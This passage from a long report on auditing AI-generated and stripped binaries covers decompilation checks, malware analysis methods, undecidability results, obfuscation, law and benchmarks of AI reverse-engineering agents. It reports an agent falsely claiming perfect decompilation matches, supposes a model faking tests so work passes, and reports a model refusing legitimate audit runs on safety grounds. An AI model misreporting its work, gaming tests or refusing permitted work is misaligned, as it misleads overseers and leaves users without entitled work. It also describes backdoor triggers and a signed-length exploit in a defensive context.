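Loops add another limit. A formula has a fixed size, but a loop can run any number of times, so a bounded checker copies the loop body a set number of times. If it makes ten copies, it proves equivalence only for runs that finish within ten rounds and misses a difference that first appears in the eleventh. Some methods can prove loops equivalent for any number of rounds, but they need a relation between the two versions that holds after every round, which is often hard to find.

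Modeling memory makes the formulas much larger, and calls to the operating system need a simplified model of what the system does. Solvers can also run out of time on formulas that look simple, particularly ones that multiply two unknown numbers. An auditor would therefore normally use a solver on single functions that do a self-contained calculation. Even then, the formulas come from lifting the machine code, so if the lifter has misdescribed an instruction, the proof may not hold for the program that actually runs.

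### Identical bytes

Matching decompilation needs neither formulas nor a choice of inputs. If source code compiles to exactly the bytes of the original, at the same addresses and with the same data, the processor will do the same thing with both for every input and any number of rounds. The error in the halving function shows up immediately. A typical x86 compiler turns the original into the five bytes on the first line below and the reconstruction into the ten on the second:

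```
89 f8 d1 e8 c3
89 f8 c1 e8 1f 01 f8 d1 f8 c3
```

Fans of old video games developed the practice long before agents could help. The *Super Mario 64* repository, a full decompilation of five releases of the game, gives fingerprints for the game files it builds. A fingerprint is a short number computed from every byte of a file. Anyone can build the game, compute the number and compare it with the published one, without trusting the people who wrote the source.

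A match does not verify names or comments, because the compiler discards them. A function that halves a number will still compile to the five bytes above if it is called "double_it" and has a comment about doubling. The check that Heumann's team added would have rejected wrong code, but not a false comment about correct code. An auditor could delete the comments before having agents review the code.

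A match also doesn't mean that anyone understands the program. The programmer Chris Lewis matched every function of *Snowboard Kids 2*, a Nintendo 64 game, but reports in *Snowboard Kids 2 is 100% Decompiled* that many functions still had generated names and that most of the graphics and audio were still unexamined binary data. The source also used some inline assembly to force variables into particular registers. Lewis writes that without it the game would generally work the same but would no longer match. So byte matching can reject code that behaves just like the original, and it can lead people to make code less readable to get a match.

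In a passage quoted by Willison (2025), in *The Unexpected Effectiveness of One-Shot Decompilation with Claude*, Lewis therefore asks for a match and also for simple C that a developer of the period could plausibly have written. An automatic check can easily reject inline assembly, but it can't determine whether code meets that second requirement.

The automatic check matters because agents are poor judges of their own matches. In *Can LLMs Really Do Matching Decompilation*, gambiconf tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 30 functions from each of two games that volunteers were still decompiling. The agent could compile its code and view the result, but it had to find the differences from the original itself, and it frequently claimed a perfect match when there wasn't one. A separate program made the final comparison, and the agent could not change the build scripts. Over three runs per game, with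 at most 12 attempts per function, an average of 74% of the functions matched. Conventional tools contributed some of these matches. Twelve functions failed in every run.

A reconstruction can reveal things that the makers hid even before it is complete. gambiconf's *Starting a Decompilation Project from Zero* reports that Claude Code found an Easter egg while helping to reconstruct a 2001 Game Boy Advance game. The Easter egg, a feature put in for fun, had been hidden for 25 years. About half of the game's code was in readable, matching C by the time of the report.

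### Snowboard Kids and the work left for experts

After decompiling *Snowboard Kids 2*, which took 596 days, Lewis turned to the original *Snowboard Kids*. In *Decompiling a Nintendo 64 Game in 84 Days*, Lewis (2026) reports a match for every function. The original has fewer functions than the sequel (2,145 against 2,995), but the rate still rose from about five functions a day to more than 25.

AI doesn't deserve all the credit for that. Lewis had by then spent nearly two years on similar work, and this time he had frontier models and suitable tools from the start. He also points out that a human team took only 74 days to decompile another Nintendo 64 game, *Pilotwings 64*, which had 16% fewer functions but more code.

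Experts still took part in about 4.8% of the commits (saved sets of changes) that produced matches. Lewis says no amount of AI could have replaced the three main contributors. On *Snowboard Kids 2*, members of the same community explained tools, answered questions and decompiled functions themselves. They also did much of the work on the last ten functions, which were among the hardest.

The hard part was generally getting the compiler to produce the right bytes. Lewis and the agents usually worked out what a function did, wrote C that did roughly the same, and then changed details until the compiled code matched. A program called a permuter helped by trying many small variations. But *Snowboard Kids* was compiled with IDO, SGI's closed compiler, which transforms code aggressively in several passes. A tiny change in the C could alter the choice of registers throughout a function, and small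 variations couldn't fix code whose structure was wrong. The agents recorded the compiler's quirks in a shared file, which made later agents better at matching.

For an auditor, this means that much of the expert effort in a matching decompilation goes into making sure the code matches the original rather than understanding it. An auditor who can accept a weaker check could stop once the code behaves like the original on many inputs. But then only tests would check the last few functions, which agents and experts found hardest to reproduce.

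TechSpot's *Decompilation on Steroids* attributes the recent run of finished game projects partly to this kind of check, since an agent can work unattended for hours if software can test whether it has succeeded. The article also credits volunteers, who in many cases had already spent five or six years on the games.

### Code that never had a compiler

Byte matching needs the original compiler, in the right version and with the right settings. For *Snowboard Kids*, that compiler was IDO. Its source was unavailable and it ran on obsolete SGI machines, so hobbyists had to reverse engineer parts of it and translate it to run on modern computers. CodeReport Global, drawing on Heumann's account, reports that exact matching can be slow and can fail because the compiler's output varies even when the behaviour is the same.

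If an AI model wrote the machine code directly, there is no original compiler to find. An auditor could write equivalent C and try every available compiler, but there is no reason to expect any of them to produce the model's bytes. Even a trivial instruction can prevent a match. On x86, "copy edi to eax" has two encodings, 89 f8 and 8b c7, and a compiler normally sticks to one, but a model could use both in the same function. The auditor can still disassemble the program and reassemble it into identical bytes, with a little care to preserve these encoding choices. That proves the disassembly is faithful, but the auditor then has to read assembly instead of C.

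Binaries that a model has only edited, like those in Chacón Sartori's experiment, are easier to check. The edited file may no longer match any compiler's output, but if the auditor has the original program's source and compiler, they can rebuild the original and compare the two files. Most of the file will still match, and the bytes that differ show where the model made changes. The auditor can then focus on those changes, using a solver if the function is small enough. The same comparison can show whether a binary came from the source its producer supplied.

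For everything else written without a compiler, the auditor has to choose between random inputs, which can miss a rare trigger, and a solver, which may not be able to handle the whole program. Matching decompilation projects succeeded on games because a compiler had produced the games' machine code, so their success is weak evidence about how well auditors could verify a reconstruction of AI-written machine code, even when agents do the work.

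### Running the reconstruction instead

All these checks are necessary because the original artifact keeps running. The user could instead discard it and compile and run the readable version. The programmer banteg did something similar with *Crimsonland*, a 2003 shooter distributed as a stripped binary. He decompiled it with Ghidra, observed the running game with WinDbg and Frida, and rewrote it in 46,800 lines of Python, using a graphics library. A Python program can't match the original's bytes, so he checked behaviour instead. People can now play the rewrite without running the original program.

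Running the reconstruction instead of the original binary changes the effect of an undetected error. Suppose that a binary sends the user's files to a stranger after a certain date, and that the decompiler missed the code that does this. If the auditor reads the reconstruction but the user runs the binary, the auditor misses the attack. If the user runs the reconstruction, the files aren't sent because that code is missing. An error in an ordinary feature then causes a crash or a wrong result, which is a nuisance, but one that users can notice and report.

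The same goes for the 25 flawed functions that no longer crashed after LLM4Decompile rewrote them. The rewritten versions would mislead someone auditing the original program, but anyone who ran them instead would avoid those crashes, though they might encounter other errors.

The security problem does not disappear completely. If the reconstruction faithfully includes a backdoor, somebody still has to recognise it in the source. Errors of reconstruction can also open new holes, and confusing signed with unsigned numbers is a well-known way to do it. Many programs check the length of a message before copying it:

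```c
if (length > 64) return ERROR;
copy(buffer, message, length);
```

If "length" is unsigned, as in the original, a message with a declared length of 0xFFFFFFFF fails the check. If a reconstruction makes it signed, the same value becomes −1, which is less than 64, so the message passes. If the copying function treats lengths as unsigned, it then tries to copy about four billion bytes into a space for 64. An attacker who controls the message may be able to crash the program or take it over. Heumann's agents also removed logic as unnecessary, and a safety check that rarely triggers can look unnecessary.

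Discarding the original also requires work that an audit could skip. An auditor might read only the functions that handle passwords or use the network, but the replacement needs all the program's functions to run. If the producer made the artifact machine-targeted for speed, an ordinary compiler may not reproduce the gain, and agents can lose far more, as they did with the settings in *Modern Warfare 2*. Each update requires reconstructing at least the changed parts again. For software that controls a medical device or an aircraft, a functional error can do as much harm as a backdoor.

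Despite these drawbacks, running the reconstruction is probably the better choice when a program is small, its users can tolerate faults, and its producer is not trustworthy. It also suits code that never had a compiler, since the auditor can't get a byte match for it. The two versions can run side by side for a while, with the original cut off from the network and from anything it could damage, while software compares their outputs. TechSpot notes that the same kind of comparison works for banks' overnight jobs. Each difference is worth investigating, because it is either a mistake in the reconstruction or something in the original that its readers didn't know about.

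## What malware analysis offers, and what no analysis can decide

An auditor with a faithful reconstruction of a program still has to recognise a backdoor in it. Malware analysts, who take apart viruses and other malicious software, have the most practice at this. They rarely have the source code, and they assume the author did not want them to understand the program.

For *An Inside Look into the Practice of Malware Analysis*, Yong Wong, Landen and colleagues (2021) interviewed 21 malware analysts at 18 companies. Most of them examined between 5 and 20 samples a week. *Comparing Malware Evasion Theory with Practice* (Yong Wong, Landen and colleagues, 2024) puts the number of new malware samples at 300,000 a day, which means that much of an analyst's job is deciding what not to read.

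### From a suspicious file to a written finding

An analyst starts with triage, which means computing the file's fingerprint, reading its header and extracting any text, such as web addresses. A Windows program usually lists the system functions it imports. A calculator that imports functions for opening network connections deserves a closer look. One of the interviewed analysts compares these lists between samples, because malware of the same family tends to use mostly the same functions.

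Triage works on AI-made binaries too, since any program needs the operating system's help to open a file or send a message. But an import list can be short for innocent reasons, as in Go programs, which usually contain their own copies of the libraries they use. Analysts also tend to distrust a strange header or code that no familiar compiler would produce, but machine code that a model wrote directly could have both without hiding anything. Source code in a compact language such as ilo has no import list, but an auditor can search it for built-in functions that reach the network or the disk.

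Next the analyst checks whether anyone has seen the program before. An exact copy has the same fingerprint as the original. To catch near copies, analysts write signatures, which are patterns of bytes, text or behaviour that a malware family has in common. Analysts leave known variants until last, and ten of the 21 analysts gave priority to newer samples.

Signature matching carries over worst, because signatures need earlier samples and a program that a model has just written for one customer has none. Even with ordinary malware, signatures do badly on anything new. *What Malware Actually Does* (Andam, Grant and Kaabouch, 2026) cites detection rates as low as 8.2% for previously unseen threats. An auditor can still compare the parts of an AI-made program that aren't new, such as open-source libraries, with known copies, or compare the whole program with its previous version.

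The analyst then runs the program in a sandbox, an isolated machine that records what the program does. Andam and colleagues used CAPE, an open-source sandbox, running a virtual Windows 10 computer. They turned off the built-in virus scanner and left the network on, so that malware could try to contact its operators. They restored a clean copy of the machine before each run. CAPE recorded which processes a program started, which files and settings it touched and which addresses it contacted.

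Only 1,793 of 6,835 malicious programs met the low bar for analysis, which was calling at least two different Windows functions. In the Vidar family, which steals information, 61 of 65 samples met it. In the Phorpiex family, none of the 200 did, because they briefly checked their surroundings and quit within seconds. Other samples may simply not have worked. Several families needed an old version of Microsoft's .NET software, which the researchers had to install specially, and one of the analysts interviewed in 2020 said that malware often "dies" within hours or days. Harmless programs often did little as well, and 489 of 1,212 fell below the same bar, so a lack of activity is weak evidence of whether a program is malicious or harmless.

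The researchers trained a classifier on the records of the programs that did show enough behaviour. In the final test it caught 264 of 269 malicious programs and wrongly flagged 16 of 109 harmless ones, a false positive rate of about 15%. At that rate, an auditor checking 1,000 programs, 10 of them malicious, would get about 145 false alarms and about 10 correct ones. The true rate could be worse, because the malicious and harmless programs came from different collections, and the classifier may partly have learned to tell the collections apart.

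Sandboxes suit AI-made programs well because they work regardless of how the code looks. The auditor also has an advantage over the malware analyst, because someone can usually say what the program is for and supply realistic inputs. Sandboxes help less with an artifact that is only part of a system. A message format does nothing until a receiver acts on it, and a program that calls a language model may behave differently on the next run.

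Malware authors often encrypt or compress their code, so a disassembler finds a small loader and a large block of what looks like random data. Recovering the real code is called unpacking. The program has to restore this code in memory before the processor can run it, and seven of the 21 analysts took advantage of this. "It's much easier to run it and let it decrypt itself," one of them said. The 2024 study by Yong Wong and colleagues describes a research tool, PolyUnpack, that looks for the moment when the code is restored. It builds a model of the code visible in the file, then runs the program and watches for code that is not in the model.

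AI-made artifacts that are hard to read only because nobody tried to make them readable seldom need unpacking. The closest equivalent is expanding the shorthand of *Token Sugar* into ordinary Python, which software can do exactly. Unpacking can't recover names that a compiler has dropped, because the file doesn't contain them in any form.

After all this, the analyst may read some of the code, but seldom all of it. Votipka, Rabin and colleagues studied how 16 reverse engineers worked in *An Observational Investigation of Reverse Engineers’ Processes*. The engineers began with an overview of the program, scanned the parts that looked relevant, and then ran experiments to answer specific questions. For example, if a sandbox has recorded a suspicious network address, an analyst can find the function that uses it and work outwards from there. Clients also ask their own questions, such as whether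 a program can log keystrokes or take screenshots.

Botacin (2024) surveyed 21 professional analysts and found that decompilers were very popular, but that many of the best published methods were not used in practice. Abusabha and Hwang describe a method that combines a decompiler with a debugger, so that an analyst can rebuild malware piece by piece while watching it run. Yong Wong and colleagues (2024) interviewed 24 analysts, who said obfuscation remains the hardest obstacle, even though 19 of the 45 research papers the team reviewed were about overcoming it.

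Targeted reading is probably the most useful technique that auditors of AI-made code can borrow from malware analysis, but they have to ask different questions. Malware usually does its harm through the operating system, so system calls are a good place to start. An AI-made billing program could do harm with arithmetic alone, say by rounding every total in one party's favour, and a list of suspicious system functions wouldn't lead an auditor to the line responsible.

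The last step is a written finding that other people can check. It should give the fingerprint of the exact file, the location of the relevant code and the conditions under which the behaviour appeared. Andam and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write such reports from the sandbox records and instructed it to use only behaviour observed in the sandbox. Readers can check each statement against the records in case the model disregarded that instruction.

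As in malware analysis, a finding that an AI-made artifact is clean needs more detail than a finding that it is harmful. One well-documented backdoor is enough to show harm, but "we found nothing" could follow ten minutes of triage or a month of reading. A clean finding should therefore list the functions nobody read and describe the inputs nobody tried.

### When the author may be hiding something

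Malware analysts assume that a program's author expected tests and chose a trigger that the tests would miss. If so, passing 1,000 random tests is very weak evidence that the program is safe. Software testers usually assume that faults are accidents, in which case the same result means the program almost certainly has no fault that affects one input in a hundred.

Suppose one program in a hundred from some producer contains a backdoor. If a sandbox run exposes 90% of such backdoors, a clean run lowers the chance of a backdoor from 1% to about 0.1%. If the producer has hidden its backdoors so well that a run exposes only 2% of them, the chance after a clean run is still about 0.98%. The auditor gets the same clean report in both cases and may not know which one applies.

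Malware analysts therefore often respond to a clean result by doing more work. All 21 analysts interviewed in 2020 used virtual machines, but four would run a sample again on a physical computer if it didn't behave as they expected. One of them described moving from a virtual machine to a physical one and then, if the program still did nothing, reading it in IDA.

Treating all AI-made code this way would take a lot of work. Malware analysts mostly get samples that somebody already suspects, whereas most AI-made code is presumably harmless. An auditor might reserve the assumption for artifacts that handle money or passwords, or that can control other machines. The assumption can apply even when no person meant harm, because a model that fakes a test so that its work will pass also produces something that looks right to the person checking it.

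### One input out of 18 quintillion

A hidden function needs some condition that sets it off. In Cohen (1987), *Computer Viruses*, an example virus spreads quietly and then makes computers unusable after a certain year. An auditor can try that condition by changing the clock. It is much harder to guess one exact number. Suppose that x is an unsigned 64-bit input and the program contains this line:

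```c
if (3 * x + 7 == 1000000000000000000) extra();
```

Exactly one value of x triggers the hidden function "extra". There are 2⁶⁴ possible values, about 18 quintillion, and trying them all at a billion tests a second would again take about 585 years. Real sandbox runs are far slower, and at two minutes a run, one sandbox would need about 70 trillion years.

More computers help up to a point. A million machines, each testing a billion values a second, could try every possible 64-bit trigger in about five hours. A 128-bit trigger would take them about 10¹⁶ years.

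Symbolic execution can avoid testing all 2⁶⁴ values of x. It follows the program's instructions with x left unknown and records each result as a formula. When it reaches the line above, it splits into two paths, one where 3x + 7 equals 10¹⁸ and one where it does not. It then gives the first condition to a solver, which finds that x must be 333,333,333,333,333,331. The analyst can run the program with that input and see what it does.

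A person who finds the line in a decompiler's output can see without the equation that "extra" runs only for a particular input, which is a good reason to read "extra" next.

Symbolic execution has trouble with large programs because each new condition can double the number of paths. A function with 64 independent conditions in a row has up to 2⁶⁴ paths, as many as there were inputs to test. Loops make this worse. A tool has to prioritize some paths and may run out of time before it reaches the one with the backdoor.

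Some conditions are also too hard for a solver. Login systems commonly store a cryptographic hash of a password, a scrambled version that is easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. If a program compares the hash of x with a stored value, symbolic execution can produce the exact formula, but the solver is unlikely to find x much faster than by guessing. A person can still read the code behind the branch without knowing the password.

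Reading fails when the code that will run isn't available. In some malware, a first stage downloads a second. An auditor who has only the first stage can see that the program will run something, but not what. An encrypted block whose key comes from outside the program causes the same problem.

A backdoor may also contain no suspicious branch. An author could deliberately confuse signed and unsigned numbers in a length check, and the line would look the same as an honest mistake. Symbolic execution might find an input that breaks the check, if someone thinks to look for it, but it can't show whether the error was deliberate.

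### What Rice and Cohen proved

Faster computers and better solvers would reduce many of these difficulties, but no improvement can remove the limit that Rice (1953) proved in *Classes of Recursively Enumerable Sets and Their Decision Problems*. In modern terms, Rice's theorem concerns properties of what a program does, not how its text looks. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no method can correctly determine for every program whether it has the property.

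The proof rests on the halting problem. Alan Turing had shown in the 1930s that no method can decide, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually finish or run forever. Now suppose that someone had a perfect checker for the property "this program can send the user's passwords to a stranger". Take any program A and any input i, and write a new program:

```
run A on input i, with no access to anything outside
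send the user's passwords to a stranger
```

If A finishes on i, the new program goes on to the second line and sends the passwords. Otherwise, it never gets there. The checker's answer about the new program would therefore reveal whether A finishes on i. That would solve the halting problem for every A and i, which is impossible, so the perfect checker cannot exist.

The same argument covers other properties if we replace the second line with a program that has the property. This works only if a program that runs forever and does nothing lacks the property. If such a program has it, we can apply the argument to the opposite property instead, because a checker for one would also be a checker for the other.

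Fred Cohen gave a more direct argument that no detector can always decide correctly whether a program is a virus. He defined a virus as any program that can alter other programs to include a copy of itself, possibly a changed one. Suppose that a detector D is always correct. *Cure of Computer Viruses* (Cohen, 1984) describes a program that contains D, runs D on itself and infects other programs only if D classifies it as not a virus. D is wrong if it classifies this program as a virus, because the program then infects nothing, and wrong if it doesn't, because the program then infects others.

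Cohen argues that watching a program run instead of reading it doesn't help. A compiler that compiles a new version of itself is legitimate, yet it counts as a virus under his definition. Whether it does harm depends on its input, so someone would have to judge the input, which brings back the original problem.

Cohen also showed that no general method can decide whether two versions of a program are equivalent. In his example, both versions run the supposed method on the pair. If it finds them equivalent, one prints 1 and the other prints 0. If it finds them different, neither prints anything, so they behave alike. The method is wrong in both cases. A tool for checking a decompiler's output can therefore prove that some reconstructions are faithful, but it can't decide equivalence for every pair of programs.

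Cohen's argument shows that every detector gets some virus wrong, but another detector might get that virus right. 3OHA's *Two impossibility results in computer virology* (2024) presents Cohen's argument alongside a later and stronger result, which proves that undetectable viruses exist. Such a virus changes as it spreads, and one of its forms can contain any given detector, so every detector makes a mistake about some form of the same virus.

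### Why auditors can carry on anyway

These theorems rule out a method that gives a correct yes or no for every possible program, but an auditor only has to judge one program, or a few thousand. Rice noted that "there will exist special methods for particular functions". The twelve-byte billing function from a phone's processor is an easy case. None of its three instructions can reach the network, so on its own it cannot send anything. A solver can likewise cover all 4.3 billion inputs of a function that halves a 32-bit number.

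A tool can also answer "don't know". Rice's theorem allows a checker whose yes and no answers are always right, as long as it sometimes answers "don't know". A cautious auditor can reject every program that gets that answer. Some harmless programs will be rejected too, but their producers can simplify them or supply a proof with the code.

Cohen's self-contradicting program is less of a threat under this policy than it first appears. The program infects nothing if the detector flags it, so the flag is technically wrong. But few users would miss a program that would have infected their other files if it had not been flagged.

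The theorem also doesn't apply to properties of a program's text, such as whether it contains an instruction that calls the operating system. Checking for such an instruction can be useful if the disassembly is correct and the program can't create or load new code. Cohen proved that the equivalence of two programs is undecidable in general, but comparing their files byte by byte always shows whether they are identical, and identical programs are equivalent.

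A real computer has finite memory, so in principle someone could list all its states and find out everything it will ever do. This is impractical because even one kilobyte of memory has 2⁸¹⁹² possible states, far more than the 2⁶⁴ possible values of a 64-bit trigger.

Sometimes it is easier to isolate a program than to determine whether its code is harmful. In 1987 Cohen concluded that isolation was the only provably safe policy at the time, though he thought it unacceptable for people who wanted to share their work. A program without a network connection cannot send passwords to a stranger over the network, whatever its code contains, unless it can break out of its isolation. The auditor can then concentrate on the files the program is allowed to change and the results that people will rely on.

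### Whether a program can hide its workings for good

Rice's and Cohen's results leave open how hard an author could make one particular program to understand. Cryptographers study this question as program obfuscation, and they want much stronger protection than software companies usually get. *Obfuscation* (2026), the first part of a series on Vitalik Buterin's website, compares everyday obfuscation to the Caesar cipher, which replaces each letter with another a fixed distance along the alphabet, and people regularly break both.

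Ideally, an obfuscated program would reveal nothing beyond what someone could learn by choosing inputs and looking at the outputs. In 2001 researchers proved that no method can achieve this for all programs. Having the code lets a person do things they couldn't do with only the outputs, such as run the program on its own code, and some programs are designed to reveal a secret when someone does that. This is only mildly encouraging for auditors, because the proof shows that obfuscation must fall short for some programs, and the one they are auditing may not be among them.

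The weaker goal is indistinguishability obfuscation. If two programs have the same size and give the same output for every input, nobody with realistic computing power should be able to tell their obfuscated versions apart. In *Indistinguishability Obfuscation from Well-Founded Assumptions*, Jain, Lin and Sahai (2020) showed how to achieve this for all programs that can be written as circuits of reasonable size, assuming that four mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers believe. Earlier schemes relied on special assumptions, several of which researchers had broken.

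Obfuscation that meets this definition can still hide a backdoor from an auditor, even though a clean program and one with a backdoor do not give the same output for every input. Suppose the two programs differ on only one input, a 128-bit password, and the second program contains only a hash of it. Any test that could tell their obfuscated versions apart could also be used to find the password.

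To do this, the auditor writes a third program that acts like the one with the backdoor on the lower half of possible passwords and like the clean one on the upper half. The third program therefore behaves like the one with the backdoor if the password is in the lower half, and like the clean one otherwise. Once the programs are padded to equal size, its obfuscated version must look like the obfuscated version of whichever program it matches, so the test shows which half contains the password. Repeating this 128 times gives the whole password. If nobody can recover the password from its hash, no such test exists. With this kind of obfuscation, neither reading nor symbolic execution would reveal whether the backdoor was there.

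Nobody can use cryptographic obfuscation yet. According to *Obfuscation (Part II)* (2026), the most conservative schemes would take longer than the lifetime of the universe to run. A newer scheme, diamond iO, is much faster but relies on less tested assumptions, and it was still infeasible in July 2026. *Obfuscation (Part III)* (2026) describes local mixing, which adds useless parts to a circuit and repeatedly swaps small pieces for others that do the same thing. Local mixing has no proof of security based on a well-known mathematical problem, and the article calls it "a wild and risky bet". Its designers hope that AI can compress decades of attacks and repairs into a few years.

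For now, understanding an obfuscated program takes an auditor a great deal of work, but nothing known makes it impossible in principle. That could change if one of the faster obfuscation schemes becomes practical. Auditors might then have to refuse obfuscated programs, or run them only where they can do no harm.

### Who may lawfully take software apart

U.S. copyright law allows some reverse engineering as fair use. In *Sega v. Accolade* (1992), a federal appeals court sided with Accolade, which had disassembled Sega's games to make its own games work on Sega's console. The court held that disassembly is fair use when it is the only way to reach the unprotected ideas in a program and the person has a legitimate reason to want them.

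The Digital Millennium Copyright Act separately bans getting around technical locks such as encryption. Section 1201(f) lets a lawful user bypass a lock to make an independently written program work with the locked one. Section 1201(j) allows security testing, but only with permission from the owner or operator of the computer. In October 2024, the Librarian of Congress renewed for three years a broader exemption for good-faith security research on lawfully acquired devices, or on other computers with their owner's permission. This exemption requires researchers to work in a way designed to avoid harm to the public.

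A licence can take away much of this freedom. In *Bowers v. Baystate* (2003), another federal appeals court enforced a licence term that prohibited reverse engineering. The federal trade secrets law doesn't count reverse engineering as an improper way to learn a secret, but a contract can still prohibit it.

European Union law gives users stronger protection against licence terms but covers security less. Under the Software Directive of 2009, a lawful user may observe, study and test a program while running it normally, to work out the ideas behind it, and a contract can't remove that right. The directive also allows decompilation without the owner's permission when it is indispensable for making an independently created program work with the original. The information needed for this must not be readily available elsewhere, and the user may decompile only the necessary parts. The directive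 limits passing on what the user learns.

The directive has no general exception for decompiling a program to check whether it is safe. In *Top System* (2021), the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a lawful purchaser may decompile a program to correct errors that affect its operation, and that a contract may set conditions on this but may not forbid it altogether. The court took "error" to mean a defect that makes a program malfunction. A backdoor works as its author intended, so it isn't clear that an auditor could rely on the ruling to search for one. EU law more clearly permits watching a program run in a sandbox than decompiling it.

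US copyright may not protect a program that an AI wrote with no creative contribution from a person, because a US appeals court held in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025) that a work needs a human author to receive copyright. The ban on breaking technical locks may not apply to such a program either, since it covers only copyrighted works. But the program may include libraries that people wrote, and a licence can bind the user even if copyright doesn't apply. An auditor who works for a buyer can avoid many of these questions if the purchase contract permits decompiling the program and publishing the findings.

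## How well AI agents reverse engineer binaries

An auditor who is allowed to decompile a program can now give much of the work to an AI agent. In one test, Grabowski and colleagues added a backdoor to the web server lighttpd. It looked for an undocumented header in each incoming request, ran the header's contents as a command and sent back the output, so anyone who knew about the header could control the server. Claude Opus 4.5 found the backdoor within five minutes without the source code.

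### The working loop

An agent works in a loop. It queries the program with a tool, forms a hypothesis from the output, names the parts it has tentatively identified, tests the hypothesis and revises it if the test fails.

In the lighttpd test, Claude first searched the program and its 26 libraries for words such as "shell" and "backdoor". It found nothing suspicious, so it listed the system functions that each library imported. One library imported popen, which runs a command. This was only a weak clue, because a web server can have good reasons to run commands. Claude used the reverse-engineering tool Radare2 to find the function that called popen, then decompiled it and saw that the command came from the request header. Finally, it checked that the rest of the program used this function.

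Claude was lucky that the function still had its original name, li_check_debug_header. In a fully stripped binary, the agent has to come up with a name. That name then appears wherever other code calls the function, so it can help the agent understand the rest of the program or, if it is wrong, mislead it. The agent therefore needs to test its guesses, for example by running the function in a debugger or writing a script that repeats the function's calculation.

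*Reveree* (Benkraouda, Cai et al., 2026) divides reverse engineering into eight stages and records how far agents got. Nine models from the Claude and GPT-5 families attempted 88 capture-the-flag challenges, puzzles where the solver has to extract a secret text from a program. Claude Opus 4.7 did best, solving 62%. The challenges came from two collections. In the harder one, agents were equally likely to work out the relevant branches of the program in successful and failed runs. But they recognised the main algorithm in 76% of successful runs and 46% of failed ones, and worked out what a valid input had to look like in 49% of successful runs and 19% of failed ones.

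Failed runs tended to repeat commands and reread the same code, while successful ones moved on to writing a script that solved the problem. Bigger budgets, or instructions not to give up, led to success in only 10 to 15% of the failed cases. Newer models have exceeded these solve rates, but the study is still a useful warning that an agent can operate every tool correctly without understanding the output.

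An agent can also get the right answer without analysing the program. Given only the challenge descriptions, Opus 4.7 produced the exact secret text for 7.4% of the easier challenges, presumably because solutions were in its training data. A good test of reverse engineering therefore needs programs that are not in any model's training data.

### SRE-Bench

*The Next Challenge for Agentic Cybersecurity* (Spence, Assaderaghi and colleagues, August 2026, since revised) introduces such a test, SRE-Bench. Experts spent more than 5,000 hours on it. They wrote 19 private programs in C, C++, Rust and Go, averaging about 16,900 lines, and compiled them with various settings and protections into 262 binaries. Each binary has six automatically graded tasks.

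The tasks depend on the kind of program:

- For a network protocol, the agent gets a client program and a few partial recordings of traffic, and has to write its own client that can take a live server through every stage of the protocol.
- For a file format, it gets a compressor without a decompressor and has to recover six archives exactly.
- For a game, it has to trigger six hidden behaviours that never occur in normal play.
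- For a harmless imitation of malware, it has to write a tool that undoes the damage and leaves the user's own files alone.
- For firmware, the software built into a device, it has to take control of an emulated chip.

In the public setting, every model used the same simple command-line framework, with Ghidra and other standard tools, and its provider's usual safeguards against hacking were in place. Each run was limited to 500 steps and six hours.

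| Model | Runs graded (of 262) | Mean score (of 6) | Solved all six tasks | Cost per binary |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6 Astra | 181 | 5.55 | 149 (82.3%) | $13.50 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 254 | 3.69 | 80 (31.5%) | $42.50 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 223 | 2.58 | 60 (26.9%) | $34.70 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 256 | 1.91 | 32 (12.5%) | $23.60 |
| GPT-5.5 | 262 | 1.02 | 10 (3.8%) | $17.80 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 262 | 0.85 | 2 (0.8%) | $0.50 |
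| Grok 4.5 | 218 | 0.45 | 2 (0.9%) | $13.50 |
| GLM-5.2 | 262 | 0.21 | 0 | $26.60 |

GPT-6 Astra was far ahead of the other models and also the fastest, taking 18 minutes per binary against 88 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Vals AI's *SRE Bench* (2026), a leaderboard from just before GPT-6 Astra, reports that nearly every run used disassembly and decompilation, whether it scored well or badly, so tools don't explain the differences between models.

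The percentages leave out runs that produced nothing to grade. GPT-6 Astra had 81 of these, largely because it refused the work on safety grounds. If they count as failures, it solved 57% of the binaries. The missing runs included all 64 game binaries and all six firmware binaries. Games were GPT-6 Astra's hardest category when it worked without safeguards, so its 82.3% would probably have been lower if it had attempted these binaries. The refusals are also a problem for auditors, since a model may decline a legitimate audit that looks like preparation for an attack.

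OpenAI and Anthropic also tested five models internally, without safeguards or budget limits and with four attempts at each binary. These are the results at the highest reasoning setting:

| Model | Solved on one attempt | Solved within four attempts | Expected within four if attempts were independent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6 Astra | 88.0% | 99.2% | over 99.9% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 82.1% | 98.1% | 99.9% |
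| GPT-5.6 Cyber | 56.8% | 72.5% | 96.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 55.8% | 68.7% | 96.2% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 53.9% | 61.8% | 95.5% |

The first column gives the average over all attempts. The last column is calculated by assuming that a model has the same chance of failing on every attempt, regardless of the binary. For GPT-5.6 Sol, that chance is 44.2%, so it would fail all four attempts on only 3.8% of the binaries. It actually failed all four on 31.3%, so if it fails on a binary once, it is likely to fail on that binary again.

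A program's size and novelty greatly affect how well agents reverse engineer it. Spence and colleagues also tried GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 on a new compressor of about 1,100 lines and on a version of gzip with about 200 changed lines. Both models solved all eight builds of each program for less than $3 a build. On the full-sized private compressor, GPT-5.6 Sol solved seven of eight builds and GPT-5.5 solved three, at $24 to $31 each. So a small AI-made program, or one that closely follows public code, may be cheap to audit even with an older model.

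### Names and protection

Stripping the names from a binary lowered the scores of the four weakest models in the public setting by 50 to 71%. The next three models' scores fell by 10 to 15%, and GPT-6 Astra's barely changed. Compiler optimisation, a major obstacle for human analysts, hardly affected the four strongest models. Spence and colleagues suggest that the weaker agents rely more on names than on reading the machine instructions.

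When neglect makes code hard to read, the usual problem is missing names, which may no longer matter much to an auditor with the best agent. But ordinary compilers produced all 19 programs, so the results may not apply to machine code that a model wrote directly.

Agents can also depend on names outside the program. When Benkraouda and colleagues changed the titles of challenges that three models had already solved, the models solved between 70 and 92% of the harder ones again. Some of the failures were probably due to chance, because each model had only one new attempt and some of its earlier successes may have been lucky.

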